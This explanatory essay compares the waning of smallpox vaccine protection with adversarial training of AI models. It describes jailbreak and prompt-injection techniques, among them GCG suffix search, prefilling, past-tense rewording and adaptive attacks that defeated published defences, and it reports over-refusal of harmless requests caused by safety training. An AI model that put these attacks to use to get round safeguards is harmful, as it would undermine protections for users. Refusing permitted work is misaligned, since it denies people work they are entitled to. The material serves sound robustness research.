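Sweden kept some of the earliest reliable statistics on smallpox. About every five years in the 18th century, an epidemic killed between 3,000 and 7,000 of every million Swedes. In the years between epidemics, smallpox killed 600 to 800 per million. Vaccination began late in 1801 and became compulsory in 1816. In 1822, smallpox killed fewer than 10 people per million.

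Swedish parents continued to have most of their infants vaccinated, but the smallpox death rate then rose and epidemics returned, at longer intervals and about a tenth of their former size. The same happened in much of Europe, with large outbreaks in 1824–1829 and 1837–1840.

The patients were now more often adults than children. This alone does not prove that the vaccine's protection wore off, because when smallpox becomes rare, unvaccinated people are also more likely to grow up without catching it and can then catch it as adults. Doctors also saw more and more cases in adults vaccinated as children, which is better evidence. These patients had a milder illness than usual and far fewer of them died, which shows that their immunity had weakened but some of it remained.

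Some people in Britain proposed going back to variolation, while the German states chose to revaccinate people, starting with Württemberg in 1829. Smallpox killed an average of 88 Prussian soldiers a year between 1831 and 1834. After the army made vaccination compulsory for recruits, annual deaths fell below ten, and they averaged fewer than two over the next three decades.

British officials were much slower to accept that protection faded. Parliament provided for the vaccination of infants in 1840 and made it compulsory in 1853, assuming that one vaccination was enough. As late as 1898, a Royal Commission maintained that infant vaccination protected people for life except in very exceptional circumstances.

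### Germany and Austria

Even the German states had not done enough to protect civilians, who died in large numbers in a major epidemic in the early 1870s. German soldiers suffered much less than the French army. In 1874 Germany passed a law requiring vaccination in a child's second year and again in the twelfth, unless the child had had smallpox or a successful vaccination in the previous five years. Austria continued to vaccinate people only once.

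*Early Efforts at Control* gives the deaths for each year. The table below averages them over longer periods.

| Average yearly smallpox deaths per million | Prussia | Bavaria | Württemberg | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1866–1870 | 322 | 147 | 116 | 378 |
| 1871–1874 (epidemic) | 1,377 | 470 | 475 | 1,767 |
| 1875–1884 | 22 | 11 | 7 | 626 |
| 1885–1894 | 4 | 2 | under 1 | 371 |

Before the epidemic, Prussia and Austria had similar smallpox death rates. In the ten years after the law, Austria's rate was about 28 times Prussia's. The epidemic had left many immune survivors in both countries, so their immunity can't explain the difference.

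Prussia's improvement may not be due to revaccination alone, because the law also compelled parents to have infants vaccinated, which Prussia does not seem to have done before. Bavaria is a better guide to the effect of revaccination because it had required infant vaccination since 1807. Its death rate still fell from 147 per million before the epidemic to 11 afterwards. The second dose probably caused most of that fall, though officials may also have enforced the first one more strictly.

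Factors other than revaccination also reduced smallpox. Austria's smallpox death rate fell from 947 per million in 1882 to 61 in 1897, and the chapter describes it as a country without revaccination throughout. Revaccination also had to reach most people to work. Württemberg introduced it 42 years before the epidemic but still lost 1,130 people per million in 1871, presumably because many adults had never gone back for a second dose.

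### Infection, disease and death

How long protection lasted depends partly on what counts as protection. Slifka distinguishes three kinds. A person may resist infection entirely, become infected without falling ill, or fall ill and survive. The first is the hardest to achieve, and vaccination often failed to provide it.

Workers in vaccine laboratories often developed sores on their fingers from the vaccine virus even though they were revaccinated every year. Many people who lived with smallpox patients also caught the virus without knowing it. Across ten studies, only about 4% of vaccinated household contacts fell ill. But researchers found live virus in the throats of about 10% of vaccinated contacts, and only 4 of those 34 people became ill. In another study, blood tests suggested a recent infection in about half the vaccinated contacts who had stayed well.

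These hidden infections make it hard to tell how long a single vaccination protected people in countries where smallpox was common. An adult vaccinated only in childhood might have met the virus several times since, renewing their immunity each time. Costantino, Trent and colleagues (2020) warn in *Serological Immunity to Smallpox in New South Wales, Australia* that this could have made the vaccine's protection seem to last longer than it did.

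Protection against illness faded sooner than protection against death. *The Pathogenesis, Pathology and Immunology of Smallpox and Vaccinia* concludes that vaccination generally prevented illness in people exposed within five years, and that some benefit remained for more than thirty. Symptoms became worse as the time since vaccination increased. Even death was possible after so long. In Madras, most patients with haemorrhagic smallpox, the most dangerous form, were adults with old vaccination scars. (This does not mean that their vaccinations had been useless, because most of the other patients in the same research also had scars from childhood.)

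Published estimates of how long protection lasted vary widely. Costantino and colleagues cite a suggestion by the US Centers for Disease Control that immunity falls almost to nothing within five to ten years, and a review of 16 studies that found protection for more than twenty years. Some of this disagreement probably arises because researchers counted different outcomes. Someone who caught smallpox fifteen years after vaccination and recovered would count as a vaccine failure in a study of illness but a success in a study of deaths.

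### What remains decades later

Most countries had stopped vaccinating against smallpox by about 1980, and the virus no longer circulates. Researchers can therefore measure immune memory in people who have had almost no chance to renew it, but they cannot test whether these people would resist smallpox.

Antibodies last the longest. Slifka describes measurements from more than 300 people between a month and 75 years after vaccination, which showed that antibody levels stayed roughly constant for life. Memory B cells decline at first but then persist. *Vaccinia Virus* reports that people still had them more than 50 years after vaccination, at about a tenth of their peak level.

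T cells decline more steadily, with a half-life of about 8 to 15 years. After 40 years, about 3% of the original number would remain with an 8-year half-life, and about 16% with a 15-year half-life. *Efficacy of smallpox vaccines against Mpox infections in humans* (Christodoulidou and Mabbott, 2023) describes people who still had detectable T-cell memory after 75 years, but also a Taiwanese study in which T-cell responses had fallen to the level of unvaccinated people by 40 years. Differences in vaccines and laboratory methods could explain some of this variation. The most favourable result comes from *Robust Adaptive Immunity to MPXV in Older People*, published in January 2026, which found both antibodies and T-cell responses in all 23 older British people tested, 70 to 80 years after childhood vaccination.

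Studies of the general population find much less. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Immunity from Smallpox Vaccination and Possible Protection from Mpox, China*, tested 478 people born before 1980 and found neutralising antibodies against the vaccine virus in only 28.7%. In a subgroup of 35, 25 had memory B cells and 23 had memory T cells. The researchers had no vaccination records, so some of the people without any response may never have been vaccinated. Lack of vaccination was almost certainly the main reason for the low levels in the Australian study, because Costantino and colleagues estimated that only about 30% of Sydney residents born before 1980 had been vaccinated.

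The Chinese results also show that testing only for antibodies can miss immunity. Of the 35 people in the subgroup, 28 had no detectable neutralising antibodies, but 19 of those 28 still had T cells that responded to the virus.

It is harder to say how much of this memory a person needs. The best evidence comes from a study of people exposed to smallpox while it still circulated. Researchers measured how far they could dilute each person's blood serum before it stopped neutralising the virus. Three of the 15 people whose serum failed at a dilution of 1 in 32 caught smallpox, while none of the 127 whose serum still worked at that dilution did. But everyone in the study received a fresh vaccination when they gave blood, which may have helped protect them. According to Slifka, about half of people vaccinated long ago still have serum that works at a dilution of 1 in 32.

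Experiments on animals show that antibodies are only part of the explanation. Mice that had recovered from mousepox, a related disease, resisted it better than mice injected with antibodies from recovered animals, even when the injected mice had more antibodies in their blood. T cells are essential for recovering from a first infection. In children born without working T cells, the vaccine virus spread unchecked through the body and was usually fatal. But T-cell memory seems to matter less in a later infection if antibodies are already present. Mice without T-cell memory still resisted the vaccine virus when their antibody response was strong. Slifka argues that this could explain how people remained protected against death for decades while their T cells dwindled.

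Mpox, formerly called monkeypox, offers a partial test in people, because its virus is closely related to smallpox and the same vaccine protects against both. In Zaire between 1981 and 1986, researchers followed 2,278 people who had been in close contact with mpox patients. About 1% of the vaccinated contacts caught it, compared with 7.5% of the unvaccinated, a reduction of 87%. The unvaccinated group probably included more young children, which may have exaggerated the difference. Most of the vaccinated people had received the vaccine during the eradication campaign, less than twenty years earlier. For longer periods, there is little evidence except blood tests. *Antibodies Induced by Smallpox Vaccination after at Least 45 Years* reports antibodies in most of the people it covered, and their serum neutralised mpox virus in the laboratory, but it says it is hard to foresee whether they are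 still protected.

Protection from newer vaccines may not last as long. One of them, MVA-BN, contains a weakened virus that cannot multiply in human cells, which makes it much safer for people with weak immune systems. *Immune Response to MVA-BN Vaccination for Mpox*, a 2025 review, describes an Irish study in which a model estimated that average antibody levels fall below the threshold for a positive test after about 15 and a half months. Among health workers in the Democratic Republic of Congo, antibody levels two years after two doses were no different from those before vaccination. Memory cells may still protect people after their antibodies have faded, but nobody yet knows for how long.

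## What does training on attacks change inside a model?

Training on attacks normally changes only a model's weights, which shift so that the worst attack from a chosen set does less damage. The model gains no new parts and keeps no list of the attacks used in training, whereas the body keeps extra memory cells for a virus after an infection. How much protection the training gives depends on which attacks are in the set and how thoroughly the developer searches it.

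### The min-max formula

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single problem. Their formula is for a classifier, such as a network that names the object in a photograph:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an input, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, chosen from S, the set of changes the developer wants to defend against. For images, S usually contains all changes that alter each pixel by at most a fixed amount ε, small enough that the picture looks the same to a person. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse.

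The inner part of the formula is the attack, which finds the perturbation in S that maximizes the loss for each input. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimize the average of those worst-case losses. In practice, the developer attacks a batch of inputs using the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked inputs, and then attacks the next batch using the new weights.

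### A worked example

A linear classifier with two weights is small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and a positive score means class A. With weights (2, −1), the input (1, 1) scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the classifier chooses class A, which we'll assume is correct.

An attacker who can shift each coordinate by up to 0.5 lowers the first, because its weight is positive, and raises the second, because its weight is negative. The input becomes (0.5, 1.5) and scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the model misclassifies it. In general, if each coordinate can shift by up to ε, the worst-case score is the original score minus ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For these weights that is 1 − 3ε, so the attack succeeds when ε is above 1/3.

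The weights (1, 0) also give the original input a score of 1. But the second coordinate has zero weight, so the attacker can lower the score only by changing the first. The worst score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which the classifier still gets right. If the attacker can shift each coordinate by 1.5, the score can fall to −0.5 and the classifier fails.

A single training step moves the first pair of weights most of the way to something like the second pair. With log loss and a learning rate of 1, the update multiplies the attacked input by 0.62, the probability the classifier gave to the wrong class, and adds the result to the weights. The weights become roughly (2.31, −0.07), and the worst-case score at a shift of 0.5 rises from −0.5 to about 1.06. The second weight is now almost zero because the attacker was using it against the classifier. At a shift of 1.5, the classifier still fails.

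Training on larger shifts would not fix that. Suppose a typical member of class B is (−1, −1). An attacker with a shift of 1 can turn the typical input of either class into (0, 0), and then no classifier can tell the classes apart. Images have the same limit. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture a uniform grey. The developer therefore has to choose an S small enough for the problem to have a solution, and the formula gives no guarantee about attacks outside S.

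### How the search works on images

For a deep network, no simple rule gives the worst perturbation, so the developer has to search for it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point in S, then repeatedly calculates which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that has gone outside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran this search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images and reached similar losses. This suggests that PGD usually gets close to the worst attack, though a rare attack could still be much worse.

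For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers ran seven steps of PGD before each update, so each update took about eight times the usual computation. The resulting network classified 87.3% of ordinary photographs correctly and 45.8% under their hardest attack. The corresponding figures for handwritten digits were higher, at 98.8% and 89.3%. But accuracy on the digits dropped sharply when attacks changed the images slightly more than was allowed in training.

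Training can fail even when S is the right set if the search for attacks within it is weak. One older method takes a single large step instead of many small ones, which needs much less computation. When the perturbation budget was large, networks trained on these one-step attacks learned to recognise that narrow group of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD, although both attacks stayed within the same budget.

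The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could learn to classify ordinary digits gave the same answer for every image when trained against PGD. A boundary that leaves a margin around every example is more complicated than one that only separates the examples, and the small networks couldn't represent it.

### From images to text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a token slightly, so they have to replace tokens or add new ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Developers have dealt with this in four main ways.

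| Source of the attacks | What goes in | What training updates | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed red-team prompts | Harmful requests with safe and, often, harmful answers | The model | 1 |
| Text search during training | The same, plus a pool of attack suffixes | The model and the suffixes | 6,558 |
| Perturbed internal numbers | The same, without suffixes | The model, with new perturbations each time | 9 |
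| A trained attacker | Harmful and harmless requests, plus a judge model | The model and the attacker | About 1.5 (different baseline) |

The first three numbers come from *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which counts the passes through the network that each method needed to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, a model with seven billion weights. The last comes from *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which compares training time with that of reinforcement learning on fixed attacks, so it isn't on the same scale.

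All four methods require most of the work at the beginning. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks and defences, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) list fine-tuning among the most common defences and note that it adds very little overhead to each later answer. But the developer has to repeat the training for every new model.

### Fixed red-team prompts

The simplest method is ordinary fine-tuning on a list of harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had one model write the requests, a second write harmful answers and a third write refusals. Training then made the refusals more likely and the harmful answers less likely. Their list contained plain requests, but a developer can also add jailbreaks that red teamers have found.

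A developer who uses a fixed list of attacks solves the formula's inner problem once, against an old version of the model. The weights then change while the attacks stay the same. In the researchers' test on Llama 3 8B, refusal training cut the success rate of an automated suffix-search attack from 19.7% to 3.9%. But the success rate of another automated attack, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, rose from 8.9% to 14.3%.

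### Searching for text during training

*HarmBench* (2024), a standard set of tests for attacks and defences, came with a method called R2D2 that searches for attacks during training. It uses an attack called GCG, which repeatedly swaps tokens in the prompt to make the start of a harmful answer more likely. GCG is slow, and took 20 minutes to produce one attack on a model with seven billion weights using an A100 GPU, a chip used to train AI models.

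R2D2 saves time by never starting from nothing. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks and repeats these steps 500 times:

1. Draw eight attacks from the pool.
2. Improve each with five steps of GCG against the current weights.
3. Update the weights on the improved attacks.
4. After every 50 updates, replace a fifth of the pool with fresh starting points, to keep the attacks varied.

The weight update combines three losses. The "away" loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful answer. It is about 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1, so it changes the weights most where the attack is working. The "toward" loss trains the model to give a fixed refusal. The third loss comes from ordinary conversations, because a model trained only on the first two could minimize both by refusing everything.

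The training run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Generating eight new attacks for each update would have taken about 1,300 GPU-hours, not counting the training itself. After training, 5.9% of GCG attacks on the model succeeded, compared with 31.8% on Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most resistant open models at the time. The gain was smaller against attacks unlike GCG.

### Perturbing the model's internal numbers

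A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can change slightly, just as pixel values can. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this to apply the image method to language models almost unchanged. For each harmful request, they took ten gradient steps to find a small change in the embeddings that made the harmful answer more likely. They then trained the model to refuse despite that change.

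Attacking embeddings takes far less computation than searching for text. One GCG attack in R2D2 took 2,570 passes through the network, compared with 20 for an embedding attack. Over a complete training run, the two versions of the new method needed at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2. One weight update took 3.2 seconds with the new method and 1,568 seconds with R2D2, although R2D2's batches were four times as large.

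The perturbed numbers usually match no real token, so no user could type such an attack. Even so, training against them made the models much more resistant to GCG and other text attacks. When the researchers ran the same fine-tuning on one model without the perturbations, its resistance didn't improve. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the p-value they give (0.0075) implies that they compared only four models.

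The same experiments showed that a model can learn something different from what its developer intended. The training requests were mostly commands, such as "Give instructions". After R2D2 training, a model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please explain to me how to build a bomb?" Training had changed its weights so that refusal depended partly on the grammar of a request rather than its content. The researchers' own models shared some of this weakness but refused far fewer harmless commands.

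Later work has tried to explain and extend the method. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises several results, including a theoretical and experimental finding that training on suffixes of a given length can protect against suffixes whose length grows with the square of the training length. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why training on altered embeddings helps defend against text attacks, and adds a term to the loss that improves the results. *MixAT* (2025) combines rephrased prompts with embedding perturbations in about the same running time, so that training includes some attacks a person could send.

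Sheshadri and colleagues moved the attack deeper into the network. Their latent adversarial training perturbs the activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) at four layers spread through the model. The attacker changes only the prompt's activations and aims for a particular harmful answer. As before, the model trains to give the safe answer anyway, with ordinary conversations mixed in to preserve its usefulness.

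They base this on research that compares fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around abilities that remain in place. On this view, a model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb still contains the explanation, and training has only made the model less likely to give it. An attack on the inner layers can bring the explanation out directly, so training against that attack should have to change more than the wrapper.

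The results fit this idea. On Llama 3 8B, adding embedding and latent attacks to refusal training cut GCG's success rate from 3.9% to 0.9%. It also cut the success rate of prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, from 13.5% to 6.8%. But these rates measure only what the model wrote under attack, and a model could pass such tests while the harmful knowledge remained in its weights.

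R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes as this method, but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours, probably because a GPU can run many of R2D2's passes at the same time.

### Training the attacker as well

In the newest methods, a second language model writes the attacks and improves through reinforcement learning. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained only the attacker, which by itself is red teaming rather than adversarial training. They gave it 36,220 prompts, each with a goal such as producing malware and sometimes a suggested disguise. A judge model then assessed whether the target's response met the goal. The attacker received a low reward for unreadable output, a slightly higher one for a proper attack that failed and a high one for an attack that worked.

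Liu and colleagues trained one model to attack and defend at the same time. The model receives a request from a set of 26,000, half harmful and half harmless, and rewrites it as an attack. It then answers the attack without access to the reasoning it used to write it. A judge checks whether the answer was harmful and whether the model refused. The defender loses points for harmful answers and for refusing harmless requests, and the attacker gains the points the defender loses.

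They also prove a result similar to the guarantee in the min-max formula. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither role could do better by changing its strategy alone, then the model answers every prompt safely. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero. The defending role can always refuse, so at equilibrium no prompt can push its score below zero. However, training isn't guaranteed to reach this point, and "safely" means only that the judge model rates the answer as safe.

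In practice the method helped but fell far short of that ideal. The share of difficult jailbreaks that succeeded against a model with 14 billion weights fell from 74% to 51% after training on fixed attacks, and to 37% after training on attacks the model wrote itself. Writing those attacks added 44–48% to the training time. A model with eight billion weights took about three and a half hours to train with ordinary conversations mixed in.

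The attacker also needs an opponent that changes. When the researchers trained it against a fixed model, 86% of its attacks ended up using the same tactic. When the attacker and its opponent learned together, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks.

Others keep the attacker and defender as separate models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the two models' aims are not exact opposites, so one can gain without the other losing. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies joint training to agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a calendar. Its attacker writes the user's request, the descriptions of the tools and the information the tools return. The defender makes several attempts at each task. It earns one point for staying safe and another for completing the legitimate part of the work, and loses a point for failing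 at either.

They found that simply rewarding the strongest attacks caused a problem, because their training method compares the defender's attempts at the same task with one another. If an attack defeats every attempt equally badly, the attacker earns the maximum reward but the defender has no better attempt to learn from. They therefore gave more weight to tasks on which the defender's results varied. They used about 20,000 example tasks to get the attacker started and another 12,000 starting points for the joint training.

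A defender that trains only against the latest attacker may also lose its resistance to earlier ones. To prevent this, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, kept old versions of both the attacker and the defender as opponents. They trained an agent to resist prompt injections and tested it on 1,187 cases in which the attacker could adjust later injections in response to the agent's behaviour.

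| Training | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 41.3% |
| Fixed attacks only | 5.0% | 31.0% |
| Attacker and defender together | 4.6% | 28.1% |
| The same, with old opponents | 4.4% | 25.8% |
| The same, then copying safe examples | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The first three kinds of training perform almost equally well against fixed attacks and differ noticeably only against adaptive ones. By far the largest improvement came from the last stage, which used no reinforcement learning. The researchers had the trained attackers challenge two stronger models, kept 5,760 runs in which the work was completed safely, and trained the agent to imitate them. Unlike a reward, which only scores what the agent did, these runs gave it examples of what to do. The attacker's weights stayed fixed throughout this test, so the 0.2% was measured against one opponent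 and may not hold for every attacker that adapts.

### Robust overfitting

More adversarial training is not always better, even when the attacks stay the same. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks often get worse on new data if they train for a very long time, which neural networks usually don't. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues for 200 rounds, each covering all the training images. Shortly after round 100, the network misclassified 43.2% of attacked images it had never seen. By the end, it misclassified 51.4%, even though it had kept improving on attacked training images.

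"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" describes robust overfitting, in which a network learns to resist attacks on its training images in ways that do not carry over to other images. The effect appeared in all four image collections tested. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than the other three, the error under attack rose from 62.7% to 85.5% as training continued.

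A developer could easily miss this loss, because the error on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. Only attacks on images kept out of training revealed it.

In robust overfitting, the attack is the same as in training and only the images are new. Networks trained on one-step attacks can fail in a different way, against a stronger attack and even on their own training images.

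The best simple remedy was to stop training early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, attacked them regularly and kept the version of the network that resisted best. For a smaller network, this gave an error of 46.9%, almost the same as the lowest error reached during training, 46.7%. Standard ways to reduce overfitting, such as penalising large weights or hiding parts of the images, did no better than stopping early. Only adding 500,000 extra images, labelled by another classifier, did clearly better, with an error of 40.2%. Larger networks resisted attacks better overall but still got worse if training went on too long.

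The finding also cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. A newer training method had reached an error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers had taken as a large improvement. The original method did just as well when Rice and colleagues stopped training at the right time.

Researchers have since looked for the cause of this overfitting. *On robust overfitting* (2023) connects it to the attacked training images, which keep shifting because each change in the weights changes the attacks. *Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (2023) studies the problem in a simpler type of model that can be analyzed mathematically. Other researchers have tried smoothing what the network learns, or looked for a link with flat minima, meaning weights that can change a little without raising the loss much.

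Language models can overfit to training attacks too. When Liu and colleagues trained a model only on a fixed set of attacks, it soon gave almost no harmful answers to them, but it did worse on other tests than a model trained against a changing attacker. This problem is related to robust overfitting but not strictly the same, because the tests used different kinds of attack as well as new requests. To detect robust overfitting itself, a developer would have to run the training attack on requests kept out of training and repeat the test as training continued.

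## Does a model trained on known attacks resist new ones?

A model trained on known attacks usually resists new ones only in part. It tends to resist the known attacks even when they carry a harmful request it has not seen before. It resists unfamiliar kinds of attack much less reliably, and an attacker who can keep revising an attack against a particular model often gets through. This section is about breadth, meaning how well a model resists attacks when its weights stay fixed and only the attacks change.

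### New requests

The best evidence that training on known attacks helps against new ones comes from an experiment by Xu and colleagues. They wanted to know whether newer models did well on HarmBench only because developers had trained on its published requests. They fine-tuned two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. They then attacked both with 13 published jailbreak methods, using HarmBench's requests and a new set chosen to overlap with them as little as possible in wording and meaning.

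| Average share of attacks that succeeded | HarmBench requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Two older models before the training | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same two models afterwards | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Two newer models (o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 19.8% | 22.8% |

The training cut the success rate by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26.1 points on the new requests, so nearly all of the benefit carried over to new requests. But both tests used the same 13 attack methods, so they don't show whether the protection extends to new methods.

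The exact figures are also doubtful. For all 13 attacks, the published results for the trained Qwen on new requests are identical to those for the trained Mistral on HarmBench, probably because of a copying error. The other two sets of results show falls of 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and 18 points for Mistral on the new requests, so the main finding probably holds, but with a smaller effect.

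The averages combine methods with very different results. On the new requests, training cut the success rate of cipher attacks on Mistral from 46% to 0%, and that of attacks that scramble the text from 48% to 2%. Three methods that search for a prompt or have another model rewrite it remained almost as successful as before, with rates falling from 94% to 92%, 88% to 84% and 86% to 84%.

Even after training, the older models resisted far fewer attacks than o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Xu and colleagues attribute the newer models' lead to better data, several stages of safety training and more red teaming, although they did not test these explanations in their experiment. But two other newer and far larger models, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, failed to resist about 62% of attacks on HarmBench, nearly twice the rate of the two small models after training.

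### New kinds of attack

Researchers had found limits to transfer earlier, in image classifiers. Adversarial training protects a classifier against a chosen set of perturbations, and Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied attackers who can choose from several sets. One attack changes every pixel very slightly, another changes a few pixels a lot, and a third rotates or shifts the whole image. Training against one type did not guarantee protection against the others, and sometimes made the classifier more vulnerable to them.

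They proved that this conflict is unavoidable in a simple artificial task. Suppose, for example, that each input contains one strong clue and 10,000 weak ones. The strong clue is usually +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Each weak clue is mostly noise, but averages +0.02 for class A and −0.02 for class B. The sum of the weak clues then averages 200 for class A and −200 for class B, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

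An attacker who can move every clue by 0.04 can reverse the sign of the sum's average but hardly affects the strong clue. An attacker whose changes can total 2 can flip the strong clue from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists the first attacker but not the second, while one that relies on the sum resists the second but not the first. Tramèr and Boneh showed that no way of combining the clues gets the average error across the two attacks below 50%, the error rate of a classifier that always answers "A".

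On real images the conflict was milder. Networks trained on several types of attack usually had 5–10% more error than networks trained on each type alone. A network for handwritten digits, trained on three kinds of pixel change, did much worse. It seemed to resist all three, but it classified only 52% of images correctly against attacks that did not use gradients. Training had partly hidden the gradients that the original attacks relied on, without removing the weakness. An attacker could also combine a small pixel change with a small rotation, which did more damage than either alone.

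Language models have had gaps in their defences that look very narrow. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings of each request and counted it as a success if any reply was harmful. Against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% with GPT-4 as the judge. Two other judges put the second figure at 65% and 73%. Against R2D2, which had been trained on optimised suffixes, the success rate rose from 23% to 98%.

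GPT-4o resisted some attacks much better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Suffixes prepared on another model succeeded for only 1% of requests against GPT-4o, compared with 47% against GPT-3.5 Turbo. But past-tense requests succeeded more often against GPT-4o, at 88% compared with 74%. Its developer had apparently blocked the well-known suffix attack, but this did not protect the model against past-tense rewording, which nobody had thought to defend against.

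Unfamiliar grammar does not seem to be the whole explanation, because questions about the future worked less well. They succeeded for 61% of requests against GPT-4o and only 5% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 53% for the past tense. The researchers suggest that models may treat historical questions as more innocent, or that the training data contained more harmful requests about the future.

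They could easily close the gap once they knew about it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell to zero. As with Xu and colleagues' models, the protection extended to new requests. But the model also refused 22% of borderline harmless requests, up from 3%. With refusals at 2% of the data, it refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still worked for 24% of the harmful ones.

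Go is a useful comparison because the rules are fixed and the best programs play far better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained an attacker that beat one of these programs, KataGo, in 97% of games. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it could lure KataGo into misjudging large ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo's developer then added such positions to the program's training.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) found that the new version never lost to the original attacker. The researchers then trained the attacker further against it, using about 8% of the computation used for the defence. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight change to its strategy. Another attacker exploited an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones. It won 91% of its games when KataGo had a moderate amount of search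 for each move.

The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training. With enough search, the defender could usually beat every attacker it had met. But the final attacker won 42% of games against the final defender, even when the defender used 65,536 search steps per move. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of games against a defender using 512 steps.

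All the attackers in the nine rounds relied on rings. The rings differed in size and in the stones inside them, but a person would find them about equally easy to deal with. KataGo seems to have learned each variation without learning the general idea, although it had many examples and was far better at the game than its attackers.

### Static and adaptive tests

The Go results depended heavily on how the researchers tested the program. It looked invulnerable against the original attacker but lost almost every game to a retrained one. A static test uses attacks fixed in advance. In an adaptive test, the attacker revises the attacks against the particular defence until one works or the budget runs out. The challenge test for smallpox could be static because the virus did not adapt to each patient.

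Most published defences for language models had faced only static tests or general-purpose attacks with small budgets. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them more rigorously. Their attacks all repeated the same loop of proposing prompts, scoring the results and using the most promising prompts to write better ones. In some tests the attacker was a language model that improved through reinforcement learning. In others the attacker used gradients or a search that repeatedly altered the best prompts so far. More than 500 people also tried to break the defences in an online competition.

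| Defence | Method | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Marking or repeating trusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adding a protective prompt | 96–98% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | Over 90% |
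| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test of each input | Every case tested |
| MELON | Comparing two runs of the model | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

Three of the defences train the model on attacks. Circuit Breakers was meant to stop jailbreaks, and the other two were meant to stop prompt injections. MetaSecAlign has the clearest comparison. On a standard set of agent tasks, static attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and adaptive search raised this to 96%. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which involve no training. The researchers used different tests for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank them.

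The effectiveness of Circuit Breakers also depends heavily on the attacker's effort. When Xu and colleagues attacked it with their 13 published methods, the defence reduced the success rate by an average of 71% on Mistral and 77% on Llama 3. Some of those methods revise their prompts in response to refusals, but nobody had tuned them to this defence. When Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to it, every HarmBench request they tried got past the defence.

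They blame the way these defences were trained. Training on a fixed list of attacks prepares a model for those attacks but not necessarily for new ones, which is the weakness of such a list under the min-max formula. In image research, defences trained this way quickly failed once attackers adapted. Only searching for new attacks inside the training loop had given meaningful robustness, and then only against the types of attack included in the search.

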